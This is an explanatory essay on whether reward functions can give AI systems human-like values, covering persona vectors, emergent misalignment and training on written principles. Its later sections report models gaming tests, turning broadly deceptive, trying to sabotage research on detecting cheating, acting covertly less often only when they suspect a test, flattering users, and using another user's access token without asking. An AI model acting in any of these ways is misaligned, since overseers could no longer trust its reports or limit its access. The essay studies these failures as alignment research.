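A designer needs a reward function r that makes V(r, L_AI, E_AI) acceptable. The human case doesn't prove that one exists, because L and E are different for the AI system. But it suggests where to look for one, especially if the system learns in a brain-like way.

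Even if a suitable reward function exists, designers could easily choose a bad one. Byrnes notes that a tiny change to the code of a reward function can completely change what a system learns to do. If the board-game program AlphaZero were rewarded for losing instead of winning, it would become an expert at losing. He also compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for being caught lying, which sound very different but are the same in practice if the program can penalise only the lies it detects.

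Automated search may not help much in finding a safe reward function. Byrnes imagines a space of reward functions with 100 adjustable settings, in which every combination leads to dangerous behaviour. A better search algorithm wouldn't find a safe one there. Even a reward function that seemed promising could fail in new surroundings, for example by producing an AI system that feels compassion for other AI systems but not for people.

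### How a designer's position differs from a genome's

Natural selection acted on many genomes, and a species can survive failures in some individuals. Suppose one person in 100 grows up without any concern for others. In a population of a million, 10,000 people would lack this concern, and the other 990,000 could resist them. Now suppose an AI training method fails with the same probability, and a company runs a million copies of one trained network. There is a 99 per cent chance that no copy has the defect and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number of defective minds is still 10,000, but the worst case is far more dangerous. A failure rate that a species can survive might therefore be unacceptable for a training method.

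Children also grow up in fairly similar conditions. Nearly all have depended on caregivers and lived among people who could reward or punish them, so there is little human evidence of how the same innate drives would develop without these conditions. That is a problem for an engineer, but she can choose a network's training data, which gives her control over learning conditions that a genome lacks.

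People's limited power may also make their values look better than they are. One reader of Turner's work argued that people treat one another decently partly because they are roughly equal in power, and that they treat much weaker animals worse. He wouldn't expect someone who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood to be very considerate. Another reader replied that some people, such as vegans, do care about much weaker creatures. A defender of Turner's approach added that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also work in aircraft that can. We would have to understand the mechanism that produces human values before we could say how well it would work in more powerful minds.

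In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the constraints that social norms and institutions place on people. An accountant with a good record may value honesty, but she also faces auditors and could lose her licence. Her record therefore doesn't tell us exactly what she would do without those constraints, and the same applies to human behaviour as a whole.

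An engineer's clearest advantage over a genome is that she can examine a network after training, change its weights and test it again. Designers of language models, unlike the designer of Turner's tree counter, therefore don't have to finish their rule before the concept exists.

### Naming a value in words

Language models give designers another way to refer to a concept. Before training, designers fix a vocabulary that assigns a number to every word or word fragment. "Tree" might be number 9,312 throughout training and use. Picking one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). In Turner's terms, the word is accessible, like a signal from the eye, because it always enters at a predictable place.

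The concept of a tree can form anywhere in a neural network. But training on text connects the word "tree" to the concept, so a designer can later write "protect trees" without knowing where the concept is. A genome can't specify values through words in this way, because children have to learn their language too.

Words can also help engineers find a concept inside the network. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a method for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It works like this:

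1. A researcher gives the name and a short description of a trait, such as flattery.
2. A language model writes opposing instructions, one set encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with suitable questions.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
4. Software averages the model's internal activity for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. The *persona vector* is the difference between the two averages.

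Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers used the same procedure on a Qwen model and a Llama model without knowing in advance where either one represented the trait. Anybody could write such a procedure before a network learns, and it would then find the concept in different networks. If the strong version of Turner's third premise were true, no procedure could do this. However, the procedure requires a network that has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language, so it doesn't show that a genome could do the same.

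Finding a concept is only part of specifying a value. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. A model trained on many novels likewise needs some representation of kindness to predict a nurse's words and of cruelty to predict a murderer's. The word "kindness" can identify the right concept in that model without making the model kind. Further training has to determine which of these concepts governs its behaviour.

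### Small lessons that change a model's character

Training can have much broader effects than its examples suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the already trained model further. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws, without telling the user. The examples never mentioned tyranny or hatred of people.

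The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. In a comparison experiment, they trained a model on examples with the same insecure code, but in which the users had asked for insecure code for a security class. This model didn't develop the broad misalignment.

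The best explanation seems to be that the network could already represent malicious characters. Such a character would slip harmful code to an unsuspecting user, whereas a helpful teacher would write the same code for a class. As with Byrnes's learned predictor, fine-tuning strengthened the learned concept that best accounted for the examples, even though no one had named it.

Later work supports this explanation. In 2025 Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction in a model's activity associated with a "toxic persona", which strongly influenced this kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its usual behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that changes along their persona vectors during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the corresponding traits. They also limited unwanted changes by adding the relevant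 vector during training and removing it afterwards, so that training shifted the weights less in that direction.

These results make Turner and Pope's hope more plausible in one way, because they show that a small amount of training can produce a broad disposition if the network already has the right concepts. But nobody intended the disposition that appeared in Betley's experiment. The experiment also started with a network that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it tells us little about what a few rewards could do in a network that starts from random weights.

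### Training on written principles

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a model on values written in words. A model writes an answer, criticises it according to a written principle and revises it. The developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices to train another model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

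A commenter on Byrnes's essay about reward functions observed that the reward depends on how one language model interprets a document. The genetic equivalent would be to reward a child whenever a small educated adult inside her brain judged that she had been fair. Designers can use abstract words in the rule because an earlier network has already learned what people mean by them. The problem of access is much smaller, but the interpreting model's errors can become errors in the reward.

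Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. It mainly explains which values the company wants Claude to have and why. Claude models help turn it into training material. Anthropic warns in the document that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect.

OpenAI has also written down how it wants its models to behave, including that they shouldn't flatter users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The developers had stated the value correctly and the model could explain what flattery was, but some of the rewards favoured pleasing users, who may rate an answer highly because it flatters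 them.

A few words can also change the effect of a reward. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests appear to pass when the code didn't work. As it learned to cheat, it became more deceptive in general, and in one test it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage research on detecting such cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but problems remained when it acted as an agent.

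The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As in the security-class comparison in Betley's study, behaviour that looked nearly identical led to different dispositions because the surrounding words gave it a different meaning. A designer who controlled only the rewards, or looked only at how often the model cheated, would miss this.

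Training models directly on principles can work quite well, judging by the available tests. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information or breaking instructions. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, although some serious failures remained.

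The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. So the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent probably overstates how much training improves the models' behaviour when they don't suspect a test. The difficulty is similar to the one in Byrnes's example of lying and being caught lying, since a model can learn either "don't act covertly" or "don't act covertly when somebody may be checking".

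Models have also departed from their developers' intentions outside such tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from the company's internal use in which the model lacked the login details it needed for a task. It found an access token, identified it as another user's, and used it without asking. The model had enough of the relevant concept to make that identification, but this didn't stop it from using the token.
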